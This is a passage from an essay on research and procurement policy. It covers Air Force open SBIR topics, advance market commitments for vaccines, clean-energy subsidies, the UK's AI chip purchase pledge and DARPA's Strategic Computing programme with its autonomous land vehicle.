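The 2018 call still required open applicants to state in their Phase I report which Air Force problem their product addressed and which government customers could use it. Phase II required "a clear and specific government customer that can immediately utilize the solution". HigherGov's *Open Call for Innovative Defense-Related Dual-Purpose Technologies/Solutions* (2019) shows that by the following year the Air Force had added "with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need" to the call's title. The Air Force's *AF X20.2 CSO*, a 2020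 solicitation, came with a template for a memorandum from the customer.

The trial therefore counts more against buyers choosing the means than against starting from a problem. It does count a little against starting from a problem, because Open firms often began with a product and then looked for a military use, which is close to a capabilities-first approach. Howell and colleagues think the programme worked largely because firms brought in technologies that the Department hadn't known it needed. A buyer who funds only the problems on its own list would miss those.

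The Air Force did not test the most relevant alternative, in which officials describe a problem in detail and say nothing about the solution. The vaguer Conventional topics come closest because they still state a purpose, such as detecting chemical hazards. The Department of Energy's small-business topics are also broad, often covering a whole area such as geothermal energy, and an earlier study by Howell found that its awards had strong positive effects. Both cases suggest that stating a need does no harm if it leaves room for different answers. Hindsight found a similar pattern in weapons research, where people with a problem usually left the solution to someone else.

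Stating the need also has advantages that the trial did not measure. A Department of Homeland Security official told GAO that a conventional topic can bring in several solutions to the same challenge, so the agency can choose the best, while an open topic will probably bring in only one proposal for any given challenge. Owners and managers of small firms said that a narrow call made it clearer what the agency needed and could signal that a customer already existed.

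The Air Force has kept both approaches. According to AFWERX's *Specific Topic* (2026), its *Specific Topics* start from a "very particular problem set" defined by an end user, and firms propose solutions. The label alone does not show whether these topics are the missing alternative. When GAO scored 999 topics from 2023 for breadth, it rated more than half of the Defense Department's *open* topics as somewhat narrow.

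### How far the result extends

Congress took the trial as a success and in 2022 required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to run at least one Open topic a year. By 2023 open topics accounted for about half of all awards across the 11 agencies. The Air Force had asked small firms to adapt products they were already developing for private customers, but some agencies need things, such as submarines, that can't be made by slightly changing a commercial product. Howell and colleagues suggest that open calls suit technologies with many users and easily swapped parts, and they found larger effects among firms outside the aerospace and defence industry.

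The estimates also apply most directly to firms near the cutoff for winning, and those firms ranked differently in the two kinds of competition. More than half the proposals in an average Open competition won, so a firm at the cutoff was middling, whereas two or three of about 14 won in an average Conventional competition, which put a firm at the cutoff among the best. The effects were no different for the top-scoring winners, which is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered so few firms that it could easily have missed a difference.

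The measures of success are a greater limitation. Howell and colleagues matched later contracts to firms rather than to technologies, so a firm could win an award for one product and count as a success for selling another. GAO could not fill this gap because the government's data on SBIR firms' eventual sales are too unreliable to compare the two kinds of topic.

Even perfect sales records would show only what somebody was willing to pay for, which, as Mowery and Rosenberg complained, is easy to confuse with need. Contracts, venture capital and patents all reflect where money goes, not whether the equipment worked or whether anyone outside the firm was better off. A firm that solved a serious problem for people who could not pay would probably have raised no venture capital and won no defence contract, so its award would have counted as a failure in the study.

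## Promised markets for vaccines and clean energy

A funder can promise to buy a product that does not exist yet, whereas the Air Force paid small firms for a study and left them to find a buyer afterwards. Such a promise is most useful where need far exceeds demand, as with vaccines for diseases that mainly affect poor countries, because sales alone would not repay a drug company's investment. In 2004 the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed that donors make up the difference through an *advance market commitment* (AMC).

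### How the promise works

In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) emphasise another problem besides poverty, which economists call *hold-up*. A company has to pay for trials and a factory before it can sell any vaccine. Once it has spent that money, it is better off accepting any price above the cost of making one more dose than leaving the factory idle. Governments under pressure to keep vaccines cheap can use this to bargain the price down. The company expects them to, so it builds too small a factory or none at all.

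Suppose finishing the trials and building the factory would cost $600 million, and each dose would cost $2 to make. Poor countries would buy 40 million doses a year for ten years at $3. The company would earn $1 on each of 400 million doses, or $400 million, and lose $200 million overall. If governments bargained the price down to $2.10, it would earn only $40 million and lose $560 million overall.

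Now suppose that, before the company invests, donors sign a binding contract to add $4 to the price of each of the first 100 million doses. In return, the company must charge the countries no more than $3 a dose, including for the 300 million doses that get no top-up. The top-up totals $400 million, which turns the loss of $200 million into a profit of $200 million, ignoring interest. The donors pay nothing if the vaccine fails.

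With a fixed top-up per dose, a company with no competitors could build a factory half the size and still collect the whole $400 million, over five years instead of two and a half. To prevent this, Kremer and colleagues propose giving each firm a share of the fund in proportion to the number of doses it commits to supply each year.

The size of the promise also has to reflect how much science remains to be done. Suppose the company in the example must first spend another $100 million on research that has an even chance of failing. It would make $200 million half the time, so its expected gain of $100 million would only cover the research, and the same promise would no longer give it a reason to start. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models the bargaining formally and finds that the best design differs markedly with the product's stage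 of development. Donors mostly need to get enough factories built if the vaccine is nearly ready, but they need to get the research started if it is a long way off.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to test a promised market for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009 for 73 countries.

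Companies had to sign ten-year contracts and charge no more than $3.50 a dose, which Gavi paid with a contribution from the country receiving the vaccine. Gavi's *How it works* gives the example of a firm that offers 50 million doses a year. That is a quarter of the 200 million doses Gavi wanted each year, so the firm is entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. Gavi pays this as an extra $3.50 a dose until the money runs out, after about 107 million of the 500 million doses in the contract. The firm gets $7.00 for roughly the first fifth of its doses and at most $3.50 for the rest, an average of no more than $4.25.

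GSK and Pfizer each committed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, and later expanded their commitments. By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 countries, and Gavi was distributing enough for more than 50 million children a year. By early 2020, according to Kremer and colleagues, it had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the original prices, it cost about $83 to save a year of healthy life, which is very cheap by public health standards.

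Those 700,000 lives are an estimate of the vaccine's effect. Some of the children would have received it without the commitment, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many. Their best comparison was with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, pneumococcal vaccination would have reached about 67 million fewer infants.

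This is a comparison with a single vaccine, and the two vaccines differed in other ways. An earlier evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, also credited a strong WHO recommendation and separate programmes to speed up introduction, and concluded that the results could not be attributed to the AMC alone. Kremer, Levin and Snyder had also helped to design the pilot. The AMC probably sped up the rollout, since it gave companies a clear reason to build more capacity, but nobody can say by how much.

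### Vaccines that were already on the way

The scheme was partly meant to encourage the development of new vaccines, but its record on this is weak. Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, had sold a pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries since 2000. When the donors made their pledge, vaccines that also covered the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials. Gavi had 71 experts interviewed for its final evaluation of the scheme and found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on the vaccines in development. Companies did introduce multi-dose vials, which cut costs and made it easier to increase supply, but there were still serious shortages in the first three or four years.

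The charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2020) objected that the donors had subsidised the wrong thing, because a vaccine already existed and the barrier was its price. The companies had disclosed little about their costs, and with better information Gavi might have set a lower price that they would still have accepted. Over the following decade, Pfizer and GSK cut their prices by only about 15 percent. MSF also complained that the two companies had received more than $1.2 billion of the subsidy, and it wanted Gavi to reserve the subsidy for a truly new product.

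Kremer and colleagues reply that donors cannot know the lowest price a company will accept, and that offering too little is far worse than offering too much, because companies stay away and children die, whereas too high an offer only wastes some money. By their calculation, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4 percent risk of the companies refusing, though the figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both carried on at $2.90.

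This is a good argument for paying generously for any life-saving vaccine, but it doesn't address MSF's complaint about the choice of target. Kremer and colleagues give a political explanation for that choice. A company with a vaccine in late trials has more reason to lobby for a subsidy than one with an early idea, and politicians prefer schemes that produce results while they are still in office.

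Competition eventually lowered the price. In June 2020, the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply 10 million doses a year for ten years at $2 each (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries*, 2020). Gavi had reserved part of the fund for later entrants, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute, but the institute had also received substantial research money directly. By 2025, 71 percent of the world's infants were receiving three doses of a pneumococcal vaccine (Secure PCV Collaborators, *Historic Milestone*).

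### Covid-19

The Covid-19 vaccines were a harder scientific problem, since no company had brought a human coronavirus vaccine to market. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which ordered vaccines in bulk before regulators had approved any. It agreed, for example, to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a vaccine that worked. The orders came to $29.2 billion, nearly 20 times the pneumococcal fund. The government negotiated a price for each order, with no common price cap. The first vaccine received emergency authorisation in December 2020.

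*Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) treats the promise to buy as one of several causes of this result. The government also paid companies directly to develop their vaccines and supported large-scale manufacturing while trials were still under way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent more than $200 million on related research. Some vaccines relied on tiny fat droplets that carry genetic instructions into cells, a technique that publicly funded scientists had worked on for decades. As with the cure for tuberculosis, demand was not enough, and the same orders in 1980 would have produced no vaccines.

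The orders may not have added much demand either, because any company could see that billions of people would want a vaccine. But it was less obvious who would pay, and when. The government settled that early, which made it much less risky for companies to produce millions of doses of a vaccine that might fail its trials.

Nagar and colleagues suggest that the pneumococcal fund may have been too small to speed up research, while the Covid-19 orders were large enough. This is possible, but the two cases aren't enough to tell, because the pneumococcal vaccines had little research left to speed up and Covid-19 research was also getting money from many other sources.

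### How far money can steer medical research

Better evidence that drug companies respond to market size comes from changes that no company caused. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population. As the large generation born after the Second World War reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and the market for drugs that young people take shrank. These changes would have happened with or without any scientific discovery, so the study avoids the problem that a good new drug creates its own market.

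Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 percent increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs of that type, or about 6 percent more when generics are included. Pierre Dubois and colleagues, using drug sales in several countries, estimated in 2015 that a 1 percent increase in expected revenue led to only about 0.25 percent more new drugs. It is well established that larger markets bring more new drugs, but a donor deciding how much to promise would reach very different conclusions from these two estimates.

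A government that doesn't want to wait for companies can pay scientists to work on the problem, but scientists don't change topics easily. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used the NIH's requests for research on particular topics to estimate how much more money it took to attract scientists whose earlier work was further from the requested topic. Even a small change of topic took a substantial amount of money. This makes sense, since a scientist who changes topic gives up some of the value of years of training, equipment and contacts. However, the requests also attracted more productive scientists, and Myers estimated that this may more than cover the extra cost.

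Even when scientists work on the chosen disease, their results often prove useful for another one. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, traces NIH grants to patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Because the NIH favours promising fields, the paper uses differences in funding that come from quirks in how the agency ranks applications, rather than from how promising a field is. An extra $10 million led to two to three more company patents, and about half of the patents that resulted from the funding were for diseases other than the one it was meant for.

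A funder who judged a cancer programme only by new cancer treatments would therefore miss a large part of what it produced. The programme would also produce less for cancer than its total number of patents suggests. An AMC avoids this problem because it pays only for the product it names. The company bears the risk that its research will lead somewhere else, which is one reason it will want a lot of money before taking on a distant target.

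### Wind and solar power

Governments have made much larger promises to producers of clean electricity. A *feed-in tariff* guarantees the owner of a wind farm or solar panel a fixed price for each unit of electricity, usually for 10 to 20 years. Under a *renewable quota*, electricity suppliers must get a set share of their power from renewable sources, but they can usually choose which ones. Both policies have created sales for technologies that could not yet compete on price.

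Grubb, Drummond and colleagues (2021), in *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems*, reviewed more than 200 studies of energy prices, carbon prices and policies that guarantee a market. Most found that higher prices or a guaranteed market led to more patents. In the United States between 1970 and 1994, a 10 percent rise in energy prices was associated with about 3.5 percent more energy patents in the long run, but only about half a percent more at first. In a study of car makers, a 10 percent rise in fuel prices led to almost 10 percent more patents on clean vehicles and about 3 percent more on improving the efficiency of conventional engines.

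Costs also fell as governments and companies installed more equipment. For most of the past four decades, the cost of solar panels dropped by about 20 percent each time total installed capacity worldwide doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90 percent. The cost of onshore wind fell by 5 to 15 percent per doubling. In the United States and France, however, nuclear reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. In general, costs fell fastest for small, simple products that factories can mass-produce.

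Lower costs could instead be causing the higher sales, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. Grubb and colleagues think this effect is weak while a technology still costs far more than its rivals. Few investors will buy a power source that is 50 percent too expensive just because it used to be 100 percent too expensive, so most early sales must come from policy. That seems right for private investors. But politicians may well be more willing to extend a subsidy when the subsidy becomes cheaper, so lower costs probably do cause some of the sales.

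One analysis attributes almost half of the fall in solar costs between 1980 and 2000 to public research and knowledge from other industries, about twice as much as to larger factories and manufacturing experience combined. Between 2001 and 2012, larger factories and experience accounted for about half of the fall, and public research and outside knowledge for about a quarter. Private research accounted for much of the rest, and the market-building policies had prompted most of that research. The subsidies worked so well partly because governments had already paid for the science.

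### Established designs and the Californian wind boom

When a policy lets buyers choose the technology, they usually choose the cheapest one available. A study of 25 countries found that renewable energy quotas led to more patents for wind power, which was then closer to being competitive, but not for solar. Solar patents increased where solar power had its own guaranteed price. Rules that required a share of biofuel in petrol mostly increased production of ethanol from crops, the existing technology. After Norway introduced such a rule, the market turned to imported ethanol, and companies working on more advanced fuels could not raise money.

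From the late 1970s, generous tax credits and favourable contracts created a market for wind power in California worth billions of dollars. In a 2009 study, Gregory Nemet identified the most important inventions in wind power by looking at which patents later inventors cited most often. The number of these patents fell sharply just as the market took off. Nemet suggested that the industry had quickly settled on a single turbine design, which left little room for radically different ones. Investors also doubted that the policies would last long enough to reward an invention that needed years of work. But government research funding was falling at the same time, so the drop in important patents may owe as much to that as to the kind of market California created.

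Wind turbines got cheaper and better over the following decades, so improving an existing design can be very valuable. That may be enough for a government that wants more clean electricity soon. If it wants a new kind of technology, it has to promise a separate market for it, pay for research, or both. *Fostering Innovation in Renewable Energy Technologies* (Pitelis, Vasilakos and Chalvatzis, 2019) found that the effects of policies varied by technology across 21 rich countries between 1990 and 2014. Demand-side policies increased patenting the most overall, but wind patenting responded better to a mixture of policies, and solar patenting to policies aimed at solar alone.

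Grubb and colleagues found 27 statistical studies of how energy and carbon prices affect patents, but only three of how they affect the cost or performance of technology. They did not compare these policies with research grants, so their review can't show which is the better use of public money. According to one study in the review, every 100 megawatts of new wind power led to about one patent in the country that installed it and two abroad, so the benefits spread well beyond that country.

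### What a buyer has to be able to promise

In a promised market, someone must be able to check whether a product is what the buyer agreed to pay for. For electricity, a meter is enough. For the pneumococcal vaccine, Gavi had a written profile of what the vaccine must do and an independent committee to judge each product against it. Companies have an incentive to lobby for a profile that fits their product and excludes their rivals'.

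A product can also meet its specification and still fail to meet the need. Kremer and colleagues recommend that countries receiving a distant, unfamiliar vaccine pay part of the price. If the vaccine passes its tests but is too awkward to use, the countries will refuse it, and the donors will not have to pay either.

The company also has to believe that the buyer will pay. The World Bank held the donors' pledges on its own balance sheet, so a company did not have to trust six separate donors for ten years. But Gavi's standard contracts guaranteed only a small volume of purchases, at 20, 15 and 10 percent in the first three years, and its demand forecasts were consistently too high, which made manufacturers less confident. Gavi says it later agreed to guarantee payment at the long-run price for 80 percent of the doses Pfizer had contracted to supply between 2013 and 2015. Pfizer lowered that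 price from $3.50 to $3.40 and then to $3.30. The reduction was small, but it suggests that a firmer guarantee can lower the price.

Europe's carbon market is the opposite case. It led the companies it covered to file about 9 percent more patents on climate technologies between 2005 and 2009. But governments had issued too many permits and the price repeatedly collapsed, and another study found that this reduced patenting.

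### Britain's promise to buy AI chips

The British government has applied the idea to AI hardware. According to the news report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, Liz Kendall, then science secretary, promised to be a "first customer" for British start-ups, on the model of the Covid-19 vaccine purchases. Her department would commit in advance to buying inference chips, which run AI models after training, if they met set performance standards. The commitment was £100 million, which she conceded sounded small next to American and Chinese spending. By June 2026 it had grown to £150 million, as part of the hardware plan in the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

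In December 2026 the UK government awarded contracts worth £146.8 million to three companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The government's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) describes chip designs meant to use less power than today's chips, including some that compute with light. The chips will go into the AI Research Resource, the state's computing service for researchers.

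The scheme looks sound on the points that caused problems for earlier schemes. Engineers can measure a chip's speed and power use, the companies already have designs, and the government will use the chips itself. It also differs from the vaccine commitment. AI chips had plenty of buyers in 2026, and the companies' main difficulty was finding a first customer willing to buy from a newcomer. The government was also backing firms it had picked, through a state venture fund that had already invested in Fractile and OLIX.

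A better inference chip is also a general capability. It will run a model that looks for tumours or one that writes advertisements, and the performance standard is the same for both. The government has said it needs British suppliers and cheaper computing, and the purchases may well help with both, but researchers and companies will still decide what to run on the chips.

A separate British programme starts from problems in public services. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* announced the programme, giving examples such as cutting hospital waiting lists and improving patient care. The programme had grown to £180 million by its first two awards, reported in the government's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). The defence company Arondite received £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces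 switch between AI models, and Doubleword received £2 million to try to halve the cost of running AI models.

Unlike an advance market commitment (AMC), the programme pays chosen companies to develop and test their products, so the public carries more of the risk of failure. An AMC for shorter waiting lists would need a measure of how much a piece of software had shortened them, which is much harder to define than the speed of a chip.

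## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

In 1983 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that tried to steer AI by its military uses. The agency wanted computers that could see, understand speech and reason, and it tied the research to three military systems that would need those abilities. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) put the cost at just over $1 billion by 1993, on top of DARPA's normal spending on computing. DARPA commissioned their history and withdrew its support before they had finished, but they still saw more of its records than most outsiders could have.

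### Push and pull in the same plan

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He wanted to fund them together, find out what they made possible, and rebuild a research community that the cuts of the 1970s had left short of money. He argued that demanding exact applications in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would fund only products with deadlines. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined DARPA, rewrite the plan around military applications.

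DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), has five layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, such as networks and a service that made experimental chips for researchers. The second is microelectronics, and the third is new computers, especially *parallel* machines, which split a task among many processors working at once. The fourth layer holds the AI functions: vision, speech, natural language and *expert systems*, programs that apply large numbers of if-then rules taken from human specialists. The top layer is military applications, which DARPA expected to "pull" development in the layers below.

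The self-driving vehicle shows how the pull would work. DARPA wanted it to cross up to 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, which meant recognising roads, obstacles and landmarks as fast as it met them. DARPA scaled up from laboratory experiments and estimated that this would take 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. The driving goal therefore set requirements for the vision software, which set requirements for a parallel computer and then for the chips inside it.

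All the layers started at about the same time, so an engineer designing the vehicle needed parts that researchers in the lower layers had not yet invented, and nobody could say when they would. Roland and Shiman found that the plan included no mechanism for passing demands down the layers or results back up.

### Choosing the applications

The Army would get the autonomous land vehicle. The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems to help a fighter pilot monitor the aircraft, judge threats and revise the mission. The Navy would get battle management software to help commanders track forces, compare options and write plans.

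Cooper asked Clinton Kelly, a DARPA engineer who had been funding robots, to help define them. Kahn had first proposed an underwater vehicle, but the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so the proposal became a land vehicle for the Army. Kelly wanted it to walk, until colleagues persuaded him that legs would add engineering problems for little gain.

DARPA published its reasons for choosing these applications. Each had to promise a major increase in defence capability, exert an effective pull on the technology, test it at a realistic scale, and help transfer it to the armed forces. The set as a whole had to involve all three services. DARPA added that an underwater vehicle might yet prove preferable to the land vehicle. A hospital that wanted to miss fewer breast cancers would not accept software for finding fractures instead, but DARPA could consider a different vehicle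 because the vehicle was mainly a way to make vision research produce something.

Roland and Shiman describe the autonomous vehicle as the application meant to drive research on vision, the Pilot's Associate on speech, and battle management on natural language, with all three driving research on expert systems. DARPA had started with a list of AI functions it thought were ready to develop, then found a military use for each. Although DARPA presented the programme as needs-first, it began largely from capabilities.

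Even so, some of the needs were real. Pilots had more information than they could absorb, and naval staffs spent many hours on routine planning. But when the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers, reviewed the applications in 1984, with contracts already going out, two members dissented. Robert Everett, who had helped build the country's first computerised air defence system, thought the military mostly needed a "much better understanding of the problems we are trying to solve". Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, feared the programme would waste talented young scientists on problems that were not ready.

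### The autonomous land vehicle

Kelly asked experienced vision researchers what a vehicle could achieve and by when. He thought their answers were too cautious and, as he later recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and the final schedule was a compromise that he considered too easy and they considered too hard. In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the vehicle over three and a half years.

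The result was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, with a video camera on top. One program looked for the edges of the road in each image and worked out where the middle was. A second compared this with earlier images and plotted a path, or constructed one from stored data if the new image looked unreliable. A third steered. The Martin engineers later added a laser scanner to measure the distance to objects ahead.

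| Date | What DARPA asked for | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of fairly straight paved road, at least 75% of it by vision | 1,016 m in under 18 minutes, 86% by vision |
| November 1985 | 10 km/h on straight road, 3 km/h round a sharp bend, then turn round and drive back | Passed, though its behaviour was often erratic |
| November 1987 | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 10 km/h, and avoiding obstacles | Top speed of 20 km/h, average of 14 km/h, and up to 8 km/h around plastic bins |
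| Goal of the 1983 plan | Up to 50 km cross-country, at up to 60 km/h | Never reached |

On these figures, the vehicle met its targets for three years. On one trip in the summer of 1987, which was closer to the original goal, engineers from Hughes, another contractor, had it choose its own route across rough ground and drive around gullies, bushes and rocks.

But the vision problem was far harder than Kelly or Martin had expected. The software behaved differently from test to test, depending on the light. Trucks tracked dirt onto the tarmac and hid its edges. In autumn the low sun reflected off polished pebbles in the road surface. The engineers had hoped to use one road-following program but needed several. The first sometimes produced a model of the road that folded back under itself. The second assumed that the ground was perfectly flat, and the third could handle hills but not bends.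 The fourth could handle both, but it was too slow on the vehicle's computers.

### What the demonstrations did to the research

A faster parallel computer might have run that fourth program, and the lower layers were supposed to supply one. But the Warp, a parallel machine that Carnegie Mellon University developed with DARPA funding, did not reach the vehicle until the summer of 1987. Much of the vision research also started late. DARPA had added the May 1985 demonstration to the original schedule, and several of the university and company teams working on vision did not yet have contracts when it took place. Three of them did not sign until 1986.

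Martin had a public deadline, so it bought equipment that already worked and kept the flat-earth program because it was quick. One subcontractor's software for avoiding obstacles worked on roads but not in a car park. Before the June 1986 demonstration, the engineers ran more than 400 tests in two months, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. Researchers could not easily submit their programs remotely either, because Martin's computers did not run Unix, the operating system that universities used.

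The academics worried that they were becoming Martin's subcontractors. With DARPA's support, Carnegie Mellon converted a Chevrolet van into its own test vehicle, the NavLab, which at first moved at 10 centimetres per second. Because no one had promised Congress anything about the van, the researchers could let it fail repeatedly.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the land vehicle "stifled" technology instead of pulling it. That is fair for the first two years but less so for the third. By 1987 Martin had moved to Unix and was using Carnegie Mellon's software, and the two groups were working well together. When DARPA lost patience, the vehicle project was beginning to pull technology forward roughly as Cooper had imagined.

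The day after the successful demonstration of November 1987, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project in Denver. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a shared test bed, at $3 million to $4 million a year, but few researchers used it. The Army might have defended the vehicle, but it had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left.

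The programme produced some useful knowledge. Richard Van Atta, a historian of DARPA, called the vehicle one of the first practical tests of computer vision, according to the Good Science Project, a group that studies how governments fund research. Until 1983 DARPA's vision researchers had worked in laboratories, where they did not have to deal with outdoor conditions such as glittering pebbles.

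### The other two applications

The Navy's software did much better. In 1986 DARPA and its contractors set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operations headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the Navy was routinely using one of the expert systems, which tracked ships' readiness and helped assign them. The system took 90 minutes to do work that had taken the staff about 15 hours.

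A related system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. Carnegie Mellon's developers had no security clearances and did not want them, so they built it with made-up data. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory, which added the secret facts and removed them before sending it back.

The Pilot's Associate also had a keen customer in the Air Force, which ran most of the work from its own laboratory. The two lead contractors, Lockheed and McDonnell, paid half the costs. In March 1988 Lockheed's version handled a simulated flight well, diagnosing a stuck fuel valve and replanning the mission, but it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flying. DARPA then told the Air Force to stop experimenting and produce something that would work in an existing aircraft. The engineers fell back on conservative designs, and no such system had entered service by the end of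 the decade.

These results help separate two explanations for the land vehicle's failure, an indifferent customer and immature technology. The Air Force backed the Pilot's Associate, but it still didn't reach the cockpit, so a willing user is not enough. The Navy was a willing user and also had a suitable problem, since expert systems were already fairly good at planning from structured data and its software didn't need to work at the speed of a dogfight. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only three cases and budgets changed throughout.

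### The turn to parallel computers

In 1986 Congress cut military research, and a new law to reduce the deficit imposed further cuts. DARPA had hoped for $142 million for Strategic Computing that year but had about $104 million to spend as it chose. Work on new computers suffered most, and some applications never received the parallel machines planned for them. Some insiders blame these cuts for much of what went wrong later.

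In late 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He compared the existing approach to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it whatever the current. He preferred to be a surfer, who waits for a good wave and rides it. He thought AI was not a good wave because it lacked basic ideas that no crash programme could supply. He cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. However, he raised the budgets for speech recognition, where researchers were making progress towards standard tests, and for the NavLab, partly because of Kanade's prestige.

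He chose parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the programme, had funded several competing designs, giving each more money as it proved itself. The most famous was the Connection Machine, from the start-up Thinking Machines. Its second model linked about 65,000 simple processors. Squires proved that such computers could work and sell. But they were hard to program, and GAO complained in 1993 that DARPA had overemphasised hardware while the software remained primitive. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

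By the early 1990s DARPA had folded this work into a government-wide programme for high-performance computing and had quietly stopped talking about machine intelligence. The new programme justified its computers with a list of very large scientific calculations, which Roland and Shiman describe as problems collected to fit a solution Squires already had. When Strategic Computing began, DARPA had likewise chosen military jobs to suit promising AI functions.

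The programme still produced useful results. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, and by 1987 Carnegie Mellon's system could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 95 percent accuracy. DARPA estimated in 1988 that the programme had helped about 100 people earn doctorates. DART, a tool for planning the movement of military supplies, went into use in the Gulf War of 1991, although logistics was not one of the three applications set out in 1983. Its admirers say that it alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman report this claim without testing it, and it may be exaggerated.

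### Why the parts did not fit together

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection". It produced good components but never joined them into an intelligent machine. They count at least eight attempts to find a way to manage the whole programme. None lasted long, partly because people kept leaving. Cooper, Kahn and Conway had all gone by the end of 1985.

They doubt that better management would have been enough. Cooper's model was the Apollo programme, where engineers knew the goal and already had most of the parts or could expect to develop them. The engineers could work backwards from the Moon landing to a schedule and spend extra money on whatever fell behind. Strategic Computing depended on parts that nobody had invented. Extra money for general-purpose expert systems or for vision could not guarantee a working program by a given date, and everything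 that relied on such a program had to wait or do without it.

This argument is persuasive about the vehicle, but it is less clear that pull in general was at fault. Pull succeeded in the work at Pearl Harbor, where a specific group of users wanted to do a job faster and the available technology was nearly good enough. Project Hindsight had found much the same in the weapons it examined, most of which improved on systems engineers already understood.

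### A race across the desert

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles with a prize. By then Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, so this time the request came from outside the agency. In March 2004, at the first Grand Challenge, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, within a time limit and without human help. DARPA left the choice of sensors, computers and software to the teams. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon, stopped after less than eight miles, and nobody won.

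DARPA doubled the prize and ran a second race, of 132 miles, in October 2005. Five vehicles finished. Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours, at an average of about 31 km/h, more than twice the land vehicle's average on a paved road in 1987.

The task was easier in some ways than the one DARPA had set in 1983. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team the route as a list of coordinates, so a vehicle did not have to plan a cross-country route or find a target at the end. It still had to stay on narrow desert tracks and avoid rocks and ditches for several hours.

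Eighteen months is too short for much new science, and most of the technology that made the difference was older. Laser range finders and satellite positioning did a lot of what Martin had tried to do with a video camera. The military had paid for satellite positioning, and Martin's own laser scanner had been a prototype developed with DARPA's money. Sales of ordinary computers had paid for most of the improvement in processors.

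Some of the people also came from the earlier work. William Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the van for the NavLab, led the Carnegie Mellon team, and Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's, had worked at Carnegie Mellon until 2003. Strategic Computing deserves part of the credit for that, as does the Army, which supported research on driverless vehicles in the 1990s, but either share would be hard to measure.

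The prize probably sped up the last stage. Carnegie Mellon's 2004 vehicle, which had stopped within eight miles, came second in 2005 after more work on its software and many more miles of testing. The teams had to find their own money, and the prize and publicity gave them a reason to. Leaving the means open also let them try different combinations of sensors at the same time, whereas in 1985 DARPA had one public vehicle and one main contractor. The Air Force's open topics later gave small firms similar freedom.

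If DARPA had offered the same prize in 1985, it would almost certainly have gone unclaimed, perhaps for a decade or more, but it would have shown much more cheaply that the technology was not ready. When every vehicle failed in 2004, DARPA kept the prize money and set another date. Martin's engineers, by contrast, could not risk a public failure, so they chose the methods most likely to get them through the next demonstration.

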